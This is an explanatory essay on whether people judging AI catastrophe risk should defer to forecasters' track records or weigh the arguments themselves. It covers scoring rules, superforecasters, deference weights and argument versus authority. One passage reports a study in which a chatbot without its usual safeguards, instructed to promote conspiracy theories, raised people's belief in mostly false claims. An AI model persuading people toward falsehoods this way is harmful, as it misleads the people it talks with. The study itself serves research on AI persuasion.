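# Track records and arguments in judging AI risk: when to defer to forecasters

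## What a track record is and what it means to defer

People who study advanced AI disagree widely about whether it will cause a catastrophe, and most of those who listen to them can't settle the matter on their own. Suppose a reader has ten hours to spend on the question and knows of two respected people, one who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century near 1% and another who puts it above 90%. The reader could spend the time on the two people's track records, meaning their past predictions whose outcomes are now known. Or the reader could spend it on object-level arguments, which are reasons to think AI will or won't cause a catastrophe, as opposed to reasons to trust someone's view.

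Gaps of that size exist among real people. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected estimates running from 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, falls in between at 10–25%. (Some of the spread may come from the word. As Scribner notes, "doom" means extinction to some people, and to others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.)

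People also face the choice about the ten hours in practice. Gowers (2026), a mathematician with no expertise in AI risk, describes one such case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Knowing that many very intelligent people were more worried, Gowers decided to study their arguments. Gowers pictures the arguments in layers, with those that jump to mind at the bottom, the standard rejoinders above them, then the rejoinders to those, and so on. Gowers had partly resisted thinking about the subject, for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring, and admits to having relied until recently on arguments from the bottom layer. Some reading, including a book-length case for the danger finished within a day, took Gowers to higher layers, but not to a position Gowers would urge on anyone else.

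### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast attaches a number to a stated event, usually with a date by which the event must happen. The number matters because vague words let forecasters avoid admitting they were wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. When a vague prediction fails, the forecaster can still claim that the event nearly happened, or that it will happen eventually.

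The usual way to mark a forecast comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Had the event failed to happen, the 80% forecast would have scored 0.64 and the 50% forecast 0.25 again. The Brier score is the average of these squares over many questions, and lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so on two-way questions it runs from 0 to 2 and every figure doubles. Published scores use both versions, which is worth checking before comparing them.)

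Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the system by announcing whatever scored well instead of what they believed. The squared gap removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, the score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

and the right-hand side is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect 0.21; rounding up to certainty raises that to 0.30. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened, so it also rewards honesty but punishes a confident miss far more harshly, without limit as the confidence nears 100%.

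Calibration, one part of a good average score, is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, measured calibration on 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. They compared the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time, which is very good calibration. They did worse at the extremes, where events they called certain happened only 84% of the time.

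Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, though. In Brier's worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to expect rain. That forecaster would score 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19. The constant forecast lacks what Moore and colleagues call resolution, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Calibration and resolution are both properties of a set of forecasts, so neither can be judged from a single one.

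### Superforecasters and experts

Tetlock first scored domain experts, who were chosen for their knowledge of a subject and not for their forecasting results. The study covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists and is known for how poorly they did. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes them as barely better than dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock and colleagues interpret the result more cautiously. They point out that the experts took part anonymously, without competing or having anything to win, so the study measured their habits more than the best they could do.

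Later, starting in 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a contest in which five research teams forecast the answers to questions about oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it put the most accurate 2% into elite teams under the name "super forecasters", which is where the word superforecaster comes from. These forecasters stayed more accurate than average, although the outside experts whom the project consulted had disagreed about the plan, and some had expected the top scorers to fall back to the average because they had only been lucky. In the second year, the pooled forecasts of sixty superforecasters beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth.

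It is harder to say how much of this was talent, because the selected forecasters also got capable teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same treatment. A later paper from the project, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, concluded that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

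Superforecasters are also far from perfect. Harford reports that on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters, the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary human forecaster 62.8. A perfect record earns 100, and answering 50% to every question earns 50. Someone who gave 68.9% to a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10. The best specialised AI systems now reach 68.8, so they are candidates for deference too, although the humans answered a different set of questions in 2024 and the adjustment for difficulty grows less reliable with time.

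The tournament's questions stayed open for 114 days on average, according to Moore and colleagues, and the organisers avoided events with a chance below 10% or above 90% because they considered them too easy. Both people in the opening example give numbers in the range that IARPA left out, on a question that stays open until 2100. Later tournaments have tested whether forecasting skill carries over to AI.

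Superforecasters tend to start with the outside view, which is based on how often similar things have happened, while domain experts tend to start with the inside view, which is based on a model of the case at hand. One question from the tournament years was whether Greece would leave the euro. An outside view might begin with how often countries have abandoned a shared currency, and an inside view with Greek politics and the appeal of the drachma. The Good Judgment Project's training pushed people towards the outside view. On AI risk, the two views can lead to very different estimates. Someone who begins with how rarely a new technology has destroyed a society will start with a low estimate, while someone with a detailed account of how a superhuman system would escape control may start with a high one. Much then depends on which past events count as similar, and a forecasting score alone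 doesn't settle that.

### Deferring

*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) defines the term as adopting someone else's view on a question over one's own, or instead of taking the time to form one. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes deferring on questions of fact from deferring on what to do. A reader who adopts the 1% figure defers on a question of fact, while one who privately thinks 1% is too low but leaves AI policy to the person who gave that figure defers on what to do.

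Deference also differs by motive. It is epistemic when the other person seems to be in a better position to know, and it is deference to authority when a job, a law or a social expectation calls for going along. An engineer who follows an employer's safety plan may be doing only the second. Cotton-Barratt fears that people will confuse the two and come to believe, without checking, an assumption they adopted to get the work done. The reader with ten hours answers to no authority on this question, so their deference would be epistemic.

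Deference can be partial. When a reader combines several people's opinions, each person's share of influence is their deference weight. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 90%, the combined estimate depends almost entirely on the weights. Equal weights give 45.5%. Giving the lower forecast three times as much weight as the higher one reduces the estimate to about 23%, even though the reader has learned no new facts about AI.

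Cotton-Barratt thinks deferring is right to the extent that a person wants an accurate answer above all else and is willing to work to find the better judge. The ten hours could go toward that work, and some of it may look a lot like studying the arguments. *Epistemic deference*, a short undated note, lists ways to pick whom to trust, which include looking at their bets and predictions, looking at how they do in a field one knows well, seeing whom other capable people trust, and thoroughly checking a random part of their argument. According to the note, someone who knows the full story, including the reasoning of those who disagree, has become an expert of sorts and doesn't need to defer.

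Most people's stated opinions already include some deference, which makes them hard to interpret. An independent impression is what a person believes based on the reasons they have examined. An all-things-considered view is what they believe after also taking into account what others think. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gave both numbers in a public session in 2024. He put the existential threat above 50% on his own reasoning, but at more like 10 to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew. Scribner gives 10–20% as Hinton's more recent figure, and a reader who sees only that range can't tell how much of it reflects other people's opinions. Anyone who averages it with those people's estimates risks counting their opinions twice.

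According to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the distinction goes back to a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, proposed "independent impression". Philosophers have a similar concept. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, people who concede that the experts are probably right remain "inclined" towards their original judgement if it still seems right to them. The paper argues that such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

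### Why this case is hard

Most disagreements about forecasts can be settled by stating the claim precisely, setting a deadline and waiting to see who was right. When the claim is that everyone will die, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this approach "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". The event that would settle the disagreement hasn't happened, and in its worst form it would leave nobody alive to check who was right.

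The Brier score, where lower is better, can't test these two people evenly, because only a result that favours the optimist could ever be published. If the century ends without a catastrophe, the person at 1% scores 0.0001 and the person at 90% scores 0.81. If everyone dies, they score 0.98 and 0.01, but no one is left to record it. Even the publishable result would take until 2100, and one event can't show whether either person was calibrated. Quiet years before then settle little, since someone who expects the danger to arrive with much stronger systems also expects quiet years until those systems exist.

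Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast a range of smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths. These forecasts can be scored because people would survive to see the outcomes. They may also provide some evidence about the larger risk, but how much is disputed.

Any track record the reader can inspect today covers questions other than AI extinction, such as elections, wars or the pace of AI progress. Gold (2026), a software engineer, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that no established field has a record of predicting an extinction caused by AI, yet a percentage from someone with a senior title still sounds like expertise. Hinton, who has offered percentages himself, told CNN (cited by Scribner) that anyone who does so is making a wild guess. Judging the arguments directly is also hard, because ten hours may take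 a newcomer only to the second or third of Gowers's layers, and capable people still disagree at the higher ones.

There are four competing views on what to do in this position. The first is that people have earned trust in proportion to how accurate their past predictions were, on AI as on other subjects. The second is that arguments should be judged on their merits, since a sound argument is no weaker for coming from someone with a poor record. The third, more sceptical view is that no existing record, good or bad, is relevant to AI catastrophe. The fourth is that people should form and report their own impressions but defer when they decide what to do.

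## The case for trusting people in proportion to their records

On the first view, people who can't settle for themselves how dangerous AI is should give the most weight to those whose past predictions were most accurate. Its premise is that accuracy on checkable questions is better evidence of reliability than anything else an outsider can see. The view doesn't require believing that good forecasters understand AI better than the people who build it.

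Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the general problem. A novice faces two experts who contradict each other, has no reliable opinions on the subject, and won't have time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties rate them (including through degrees and other credentials), what interests or biases they have, and how their past claims turned out.

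Arguments come first on the list, but Goldman thinks they are hard for a novice to use. Most of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true, and the novice is also poorly placed to judge how well they support the conclusion. But a novice can follow how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other keeps leaving points unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice is judging the experts' performance rather than the argument itself. It is fragile, since a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are.

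Counting heads goes wrong when experts copy each other. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it's true as if it's false, so that hearing their opinion doubles the odds. A second expert has an 80% chance of going along with the first, whether the first is right or wrong. The two opinions together still only double the odds:

(2 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.8) = 2

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right. People who study AI risk read each other's work, and Hinton's two numbers show how much a person's stated estimate can change when they account for colleagues' opinions. Credentials have a similar weakness, because they record the approval of established experts.

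Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites research in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. But often both experts have something at stake. Staff at AI companies gain if the technology sells, while organisations that warn about it use those warnings to raise money. Goldman adds that researchers across a whole field may exaggerate their findings to protect their funding, and outsiders will struggle to notice.

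Goldman writes that an expert's past success "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". He argues that novices can check an expert's old answers without sharing the expertise, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and obvious to everyone later. Today an untrained person could only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer has information or a method that other people lack.

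The astronomer might just be lucky. Goldman replies that many expert questions have a vast number of possible answers. A doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands probably didn't guess. This reply works less well for forecasting tournaments, where many questions have only two answers. Someone tossing a coin has a one in 32 chance of getting five such questions right, so a record on these questions has to be long before it is good evidence of skill.

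Goldman also admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research the witnesses. Tournaments now supply records, though only for the people who enter them. But a novice who has verified a few experts also has some reason to believe the people those experts trained or vouch for.

### Why being convinced may count for little

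Much of the view's appeal comes from doubts about the obvious alternative, which is to read the arguments and side with the better ones. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2019) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding the case so obviously correct that rebuttals hardly seemed worth looking for. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander went on to read other crackpots, several of whom made equally overwhelming cases that contradicted each other. Noah's Flood, for example, can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since all of these arguments had seemed practically proven and at least some had to be wrong, Alexander concluded that feeling convinced about ancient history was worthless as evidence, and believed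 the archaeology professors instead.

The reasoning is Bayesian. Suppose that correct arguments on some subject convince a reader 80% of the time. If incorrect ones do too, being convinced should not change the reader's odds that an argument is correct. If incorrect ones convince the reader 60% of the time, being convinced should raise those odds by only a third, even if the argument felt like a proof.

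Alexander applies this only to famously deceptive arguments in fields Alexander knows little about, and in most other cases trusts their own reason. The advice for everyone else is much broader. Alexander thinks that 99% of people, 99% of the time, are wrong to accept a conclusion just because they can't fault the argument for it. Still, Alexander is glad that some people never learn the lesson, because only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. The essay's fallback is to trust people with professorships, not people with scored predictions. So the essay gives novices a reason to distrust their own sense of a good argument, but the case for relying on track records also needs Goldman's reasoning.

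Bad arguments may convince people as well as good ones do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between these two effects was small enough to be chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84.

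Other results from the same experiments give more reason to trust arguments. The case against a conspiracy theory shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, while the case for it did so in only 7%. After a chatbot had talked people into a theory, a second conversation rebutting the false claims lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In another experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate claims. This made it roughly two-thirds less effective at spreading conspiracy theories, but it remained about as effective at debunking them.

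So one-sided reading looks nearly useless, and reading with rebuttals looks much better. But the people in the experiment learned that the first chatbot had misled them, and the rebuttal identified each of its false claims. A newcomer to AI risk gets competing rebuttals, and nobody tells them which arguments are misleading. They will also tend to like the arguments they already agree with. According to *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, people's prior beliefs affect how good an argument seems to them more than its actual quality does.

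### Which arguments reach the reader

Even a reader with perfect judgement can only judge the arguments they come across. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) relays Philip Trammell's account of how this misleads people. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and each person judges the strength of those arguments with some random error. Those who aren't impressed drop out, the rest stay for a second round, and so on.

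Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step case, each step persuades 70% of those who hear it, and those who aren't persuaded leave. Then 168 people will accept the whole case. They will know that every step persuaded most of the people who heard it, so each sceptic's objection will look to them like a mistake that only a minority make. They will also know that most people who reached the last step are believers. But if all 1,000 had heard all five steps, and their reactions to the steps were independent, 83% would have rejected at least one. These numbers are the same whether or not the claim is true.

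The arguments about AI risk may have been filtered in this way. A small and clever community has spent years building the case that AI could kill everyone, and no comparable group works full time on the case against. People who find the idea absurd when they first hear it usually move on to something else, so the best sceptical case may never have been written. The reader with ten hours would then be comparing a polished argument with a few hasty objections.

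People who take the danger seriously answer that both sides have argued for so long that anyone who looks can find the main objections. One of them, Raemon, replied to Noosphere89 by describing how he or she had held back from the arguments for AI risk because a clever person might make a false case sound convincing, but grew more confident over about four years of reading critics who seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for what it criticises, but thought that selection effects are so strong and so hard to remove that arguments can only ever provide limited evidence.

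Tournament records have less of this problem because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and forecasters can't withdraw predictions that turn out wrong. A forecaster or admirer who compiles a list of successes afterwards can leave out the failures.

### Deference that happens anyway

A more practical reason to examine records is that people already defer, and might as well know the records of those they defer to. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, considers it reasonable for newcomers to be influenced when someone they respect has studied AI risk for years and is very worried. But views also spread through what Garfinkel calls deference cascades. A newcomer picks up an estimate from a friend, who picked it up from someone well known, and perhaps neither knows how reliable that person's earlier forecasts were.

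Garfinkel thinks that if people who work on catastrophic risks overestimate the danger from AI, they may neglect other dangers, become anxious and isolated, and come across as irrational or cultish, which drives away recruits they need. One commenter on the post quantified the first of these harms. Someone who gives AI doom a 99.99% chance should expect work on preventing extinction by pandemic to matter in only one future out of 10,000, while someone who gives it less than 50% should expect that work to matter in more than half of them.

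A reader could avoid records altogether by taking the average view of intelligent people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. Garfinkel prefers that to following one famous person but still calls it far from optimal. Some people deserve more weight than others, and the group may lean towards high estimates because of who chooses to join it, which is Trammell's filter again. Garfinkel doesn't want records to replace arguments, either. Non-experts do and should use both, so people should discuss both in public. (The post's examples all come from Yudkowsky's career, and what they show about one person's reliability is a separate dispute.)

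### From a record to a weight

To turn the view into arithmetic, start by giving each forecaster some prior trust, which can reflect credentials, interests and anything else on Goldman's list. Then take the probabilities the forecaster gave to what actually happened, multiply them together, and raise the result to the power λ:

weight ∝ prior trust × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^λ

Here *p*₁ is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome of the first question. If they gave 30% to an event that didn't happen, *p*₁ is 0.7. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The last step is to scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The exponent λ is the relevance factor, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much success on past questions should count on the present one.

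Suppose forecasters A and B gave probabilities for three events, all of which then occurred. A gave 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.03. B gave 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.15, so the record favours B by 5 to 1. Now A puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and B puts it at 20%. If the reader trusted them equally to begin with, the combined estimate depends on λ as follows.

| λ | B's weight for each unit of A's | Combined estimate |
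|---|---|---|
| 0 (record ignored) | 1 | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 14% |
| 1 (full relevance) | 5 | 17% |

Prior trust can cancel this effect. A reader who initially trusted A five times as much as B would be back at 10.5% even if λ were 1.

The example is only an illustration, since three questions are far too few to rely on. The first question alone puts B ahead by 3 to 1, while the third doesn't favor either forecaster because both said 50%. B is ahead mostly because A did badly. A's Brier score on the three questions is 0.46, and B's is 0.22, which is hardly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

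When λ is 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem applied to the rival hypotheses that A's probabilities are right and that B's are. Computer scientists have long used similar formulas. *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1994) describes algorithms that multiply an expert's weight by a constant below 1 for every mistake, and improves on them. If the constant is 0.5, three extra mistakes cut an expert's influence to an eighth. Herrmann (2022) applies this branch of machine learning, known as prediction with expert advice, to Goldman's problem and argues that political decisions should draw on experts weighted by their past success.

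These methods are attractive because they offer a guarantee that holds whatever happens. If the reader had applied the formula from the start, with λ at 1 and equal trust, the combined forecasts for the three events would have been 40%, 45% and 50%, as weight moved from A to B. Those multiply to 0.09, the average of A's 0.03 and B's 0.15. An average of two positive numbers is always more than half the larger one, so the combination can never fall below half of the better forecaster's product. With ten forecasters, the limit is a tenth of the best one's product. Over a long series of questions, that loss becomes trivial per question, so a novice does almost as well as the best adviser in the group without having known at the start who it was.

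The guarantee depends on how good the group's forecasters are, though, and it covers only questions that get resolved. Each forecast on a resolved question also shrinks a forecaster's product, so someone who had never forecast anything would rank first with a product of 1. One remedy is to treat forecasters who skip a question as if they had given the group's combined probability, which leaves their share of the weight unchanged.

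Huang's *Track Records* gives a more serious warning, based on a computer model in which simulated scientists try to work out how biased a coin is. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round. In one version they rely only on their own tosses, and in the other they also use the opinions of the colleagues who have best predicted the tosses so far. Using those opinions made the community less accurate, even though every record was public and correctly scored. Some scientists had good early records through luck, and everyone moved towards their opinions. Opinions then became so alike that records no longer distinguished the better scientists from the worse. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until round 51 before consulting anyone's record.

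Huang's model suggests that trusting people in proportion to their records requires long records and forecasters who haven't been copying each other. It doesn't show that a reader with ten hours should ignore records, because Huang's scientists, unlike Goldman's novice, gather their own evidence. Huang also points out that philosophers dispute whether a plain average is the right way to pool opinions. The choice of method can matter as much as the weights. With equal weights, averaging the logarithms of A's and B's odds gives about 5%, while a plain average of their probabilities gives 10.5%.

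### Choosing λ

People who reject the view usually dispute the value of λ, not the multiplication. Setting λ at 0.2 means counting five past questions as much as one question directly on the subject. People who think good forecasters have general habits, such as starting from base rates and not overclaiming, will want a high value. But anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlike anything forecasters have faced will want a value near zero, and at zero the record doesn't count at all.

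Even with a low λ, a long record can give the better forecaster most of the weight. If B had beaten A at the same rate over thirty questions instead of three, λ = 0.2 would give B 25 times A's weight and put the estimate at about 19%. A critic who thinks no number of election forecasts should settle a question about superhuman machines has to make λ shrink as the record grows, or set it to zero.

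The main difficulty for this view is that the reader can't choose λ without some idea of what an AI catastrophe would involve. A record of forecasting AI progress and politics looks relevant if the danger would build up gradually, through better products, accidents and political reactions, but much less relevant if it would come from a sudden jump to systems unlike any before them. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how the danger would arrive, so to choose λ the reader has to judge some of the arguments about AI, which the view was supposed to make unnecessary.

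The best reply is that this judgement is smaller and easier to check than the one it replaces. The reader has to decide how far forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. Researchers can partly measure this by checking whether people who forecast politics well also forecast AI well, or whether people who succeed over months also succeed over decades. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post on how to assess experts, suggests also looking at what makes an expert accurate, because this gives a better idea of how far their expertise will generalise than their accuracy alone. A forecaster who succeeds by knowing a lot about Greek politics has less to offer on AI than one who succeeds by noticing when a base rate applies. The reader can also fix λ before finding out whose record is better, so that they aren't tempted to pick a value that favours the answer they already like.

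Sometimes the exact value of λ won't matter. With A and B, moving λ from 0 to 1 only raises the estimate from 10.5% to 17%, and many readers would act the same way at either figure. λ matters more for the two people who gave 1% and 90%. With λ at 1, a record 5 to 1 in favour of the pessimist would raise their combined estimate from 45.5% to 75%, and the same record in favour of the optimist would lower it to 16%.

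## The case for judging the arguments themselves

Readers already have to judge some arguments about AI to choose λ, and on the second view they should judge the rest too. An expert's opinion is worth something because the expert has good reasons for it, so a reader who can learn those reasons should weigh them instead. The expert's record then matters only when the reasons are unavailable or the reader can't check them.

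### How an argument can make its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky (2007) introduces the idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority* with a listener, Arthur, and four speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each assert something surprising about rocks. Arthur judges Barry's claim 90% likely and Charles's 10%, which is sensible when all he can judge by is who is speaking. David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics and support it with the best argument they can give. David's argument is detailed and has references, while Ernie's depends on several leaps of faith. Arthur judges David's claim 90% likely and Ernie's 10%.

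Authority and argument turn out to be different kinds of evidence when we hold one of them equal. If Barry and Charles now produce equally good technical cases, and their references check out, Barry's lead over Charles almost disappears. But if David and Ernie have the same credentials, whatever those credentials are, David's lead over Ernie stays where it was. The speaker's authority adds little for someone who has the whole argument, while the argument is still useful to someone who knows only the speaker's authority.

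Probability theory allows for this, because two pieces of evidence needn't be independent. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. If nothing else makes the pavement slippery, a person who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. A person who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that, because night was evidence only about whether the sprinkler was on. In technical terms, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

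Argument and authority form a similar chain:

truth → argument → expert's belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist. Experts come across those arguments and change their minds. A reader who knows only what an expert believes has to reason backwards, from the belief to the likely existence of good arguments, and from there to the truth. A reader who already has the argument can skip the first of those steps, and the expert's belief had nothing else to offer. As a conditional probability:

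P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

So if the people at 1% and 90% each wrote down everything that had persuaded them, and the reader could follow and check all of it, the reader could ignore both track records. A sound argument from someone with a string of failed predictions would count for as much as the same argument from a superforecaster. (Yudkowsky is also the forecaster whose record Garfinkel criticises, so the principle is convenient for its author. By the principle itself, that is no reason to reject it.)

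Yudkowsky states several limits. Arthur must know enough to understand the technical arguments, because otherwise they are "just impressive noises" and he is back to judging the speaker. Ernie's credentials stop mattering only if his argument includes every step and source he relied on, including any authorities. Even then, some reliance on authority remains, because a good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and hearing the evidence a speaker considered can't make up for evidence the speaker missed. Where an argument doesn't reduce to mathematics, judging the strength of a step may also take intuitions that come only with thirty years in the field. Yudkowsky accepts that a statement about Bayesian probability deserves slightly more belief if it comes from E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than if it comes from Yudkowsky. But when Yudkowsky found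 a small error in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra mattered more than Jaynes's extra experience.

An expert's belief can also track the truth through evidence and intuition that the argument leaves out. If a claim about AI is false, an experienced researcher may know of a counterexample that the argument omits, or may suspect from years of failed projects that one of the steps won't work. The researcher's doubt then gives even a reader who fully understands the argument evidence that it doesn't contain.

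One commenter on the post objected that full technical cases are rare outside a few fields, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Someone agreed but replied that people still trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments, since experts follow the herd too and errors in mathematics go unnoticed. Yudkowsky made an exception for global warming, arguing that so many observations bear on it that a person who tried to check the evidence would be even worse off than one who tried to pick the right authority.

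AI risk falls in between. The main arguments are fairly short and mostly in ordinary language, so a newcomer can follow them. But few of their steps reduce to algebra, and a reader who understands every sentence may still have no good way to tell how strong a step is.

### What happens when the reader's checking is imperfect

Suppose a reader checks 100 arguments and half of them are sound, meaning that their premises are true and their conclusions follow. The reader never finds a flaw in a sound argument but misses the flaw in half of the unsound ones. So 75 arguments pass, 50 of them sound and 25 unsound. If the reader finds no flaw in an argument, the chance that it is sound is 50/75, or about 67%.

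Now suppose an expert reads the same arguments and endorses 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. If the expert's errors are independent of the reader's, the expert will endorse 40 of the 50 sound arguments that passed the reader's check and 5 of the 25 unsound ones. An argument that both accept therefore has a 40/45, or 89%, chance of being sound. The expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by four whether or not the reader has checked it, though this adds fewer percentage points if the reader is already confident.

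| Share of flaws the reader misses | Chance the argument is sound, after reading | If the expert also endorses it | If the expert rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no real check) | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 33% |
| 25% | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 98% | 71% |
| 0% (perfect check) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Yudkowsky's equation holds exactly only in the bottom row, where the expert adds nothing. The last column is the most useful for AI risk, because almost every argument on the subject has a respected critic. A reader who misses half of all flaws should lower their confidence that the argument is sound from 67% to 33% on hearing that the expert has read it and thinks it fails. A reader who misses only one flaw in ten can still think the argument is probably sound. Whether it makes sense to disagree with an expert depends on how good the reader is at finding mistakes, and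 few people have measured that about themselves.

The 89% figure also rests on the generous assumption that the reader's errors are independent of the expert's. Suppose the reader learned the subject from the expert's own writing, and all ten of the unsound arguments that the expert endorses are among the 25 whose flaws the reader missed. Then 40 sound arguments and 10 unsound ones satisfy both people, and the chance that an argument they both accept is sound falls to 80%. The expert's endorsement alone would have given the same 80%, so the reader's own assessment adds nothing when the blind spots are completely shared. If the expert instead reliably catches the particular mistakes that the reader misses, the chance rises above 89%, which is a reason to seek out people from a different background.

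The starting assumption that half of the arguments are sound matters as much as anyone's skill at judging them. If only one argument in ten on the subject is sound, an argument in which a reader finds no flaw has an 18% chance of being sound, and an expert's endorsement raises that to 47%. Alexander's situation with the rewriters of ancient history may have been closer to this.

An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. A reader who gives an argument for catastrophe a 67% chance of being sound, and who would put the risk at 10% if it weren't, should put the risk at 70% overall. (Many arguments about AI conclude only that a catastrophe is likely, which would bring the figure down.)

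Some of the worst flaws in an argument are omissions, which a line-by-line check won't find. In a follow-up comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel gives the example of early arguments for a fast take-off, in which AI would go very quickly from modest to superhuman abilities. Garfinkel thinks those arguments didn't justify great confidence in the early or mid-2000s, because their authors hadn't yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower take-off. When people later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to the slower picture, though Garfinkel doesn't claim that there is now a consensus against fast take-off. The episode is a reason not to trust an argument just because one can't see what is wrong with it, but these readers changed their minds because of further arguments, not anyone's forecasting score.

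### More information or better judgement

How much an expert's belief adds also depends on what makes that person an expert. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes an expert who has more information from one who is better at weighing it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, draws much the same distinction using a weather forecaster. She may have plenty of data but be too drunk to judge it well, or she may be sober and have good judgement but not know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. If she gives rain a 5% chance in the second case, the listener should work out what she would say if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure or ignore it.

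Elga writes this as two rules. Let P′ stand for the adviser's probabilities, H for the claim and X for whatever the listener knows that the adviser doesn't. Someone who defers to the adviser's information and judgement alike follows the rule

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

while someone who defers only to her judgement follows

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

An engineer at an AI company who has seen unpublished test results knows something the reader doesn't. Once the engineer publishes the results, the reader needs to know only what they were. Yudkowsky's principle works best in this case. If the engineer can't publish, the reader still has a reason to defer, because the engineer's belief is the only evidence the reader can get about the results.

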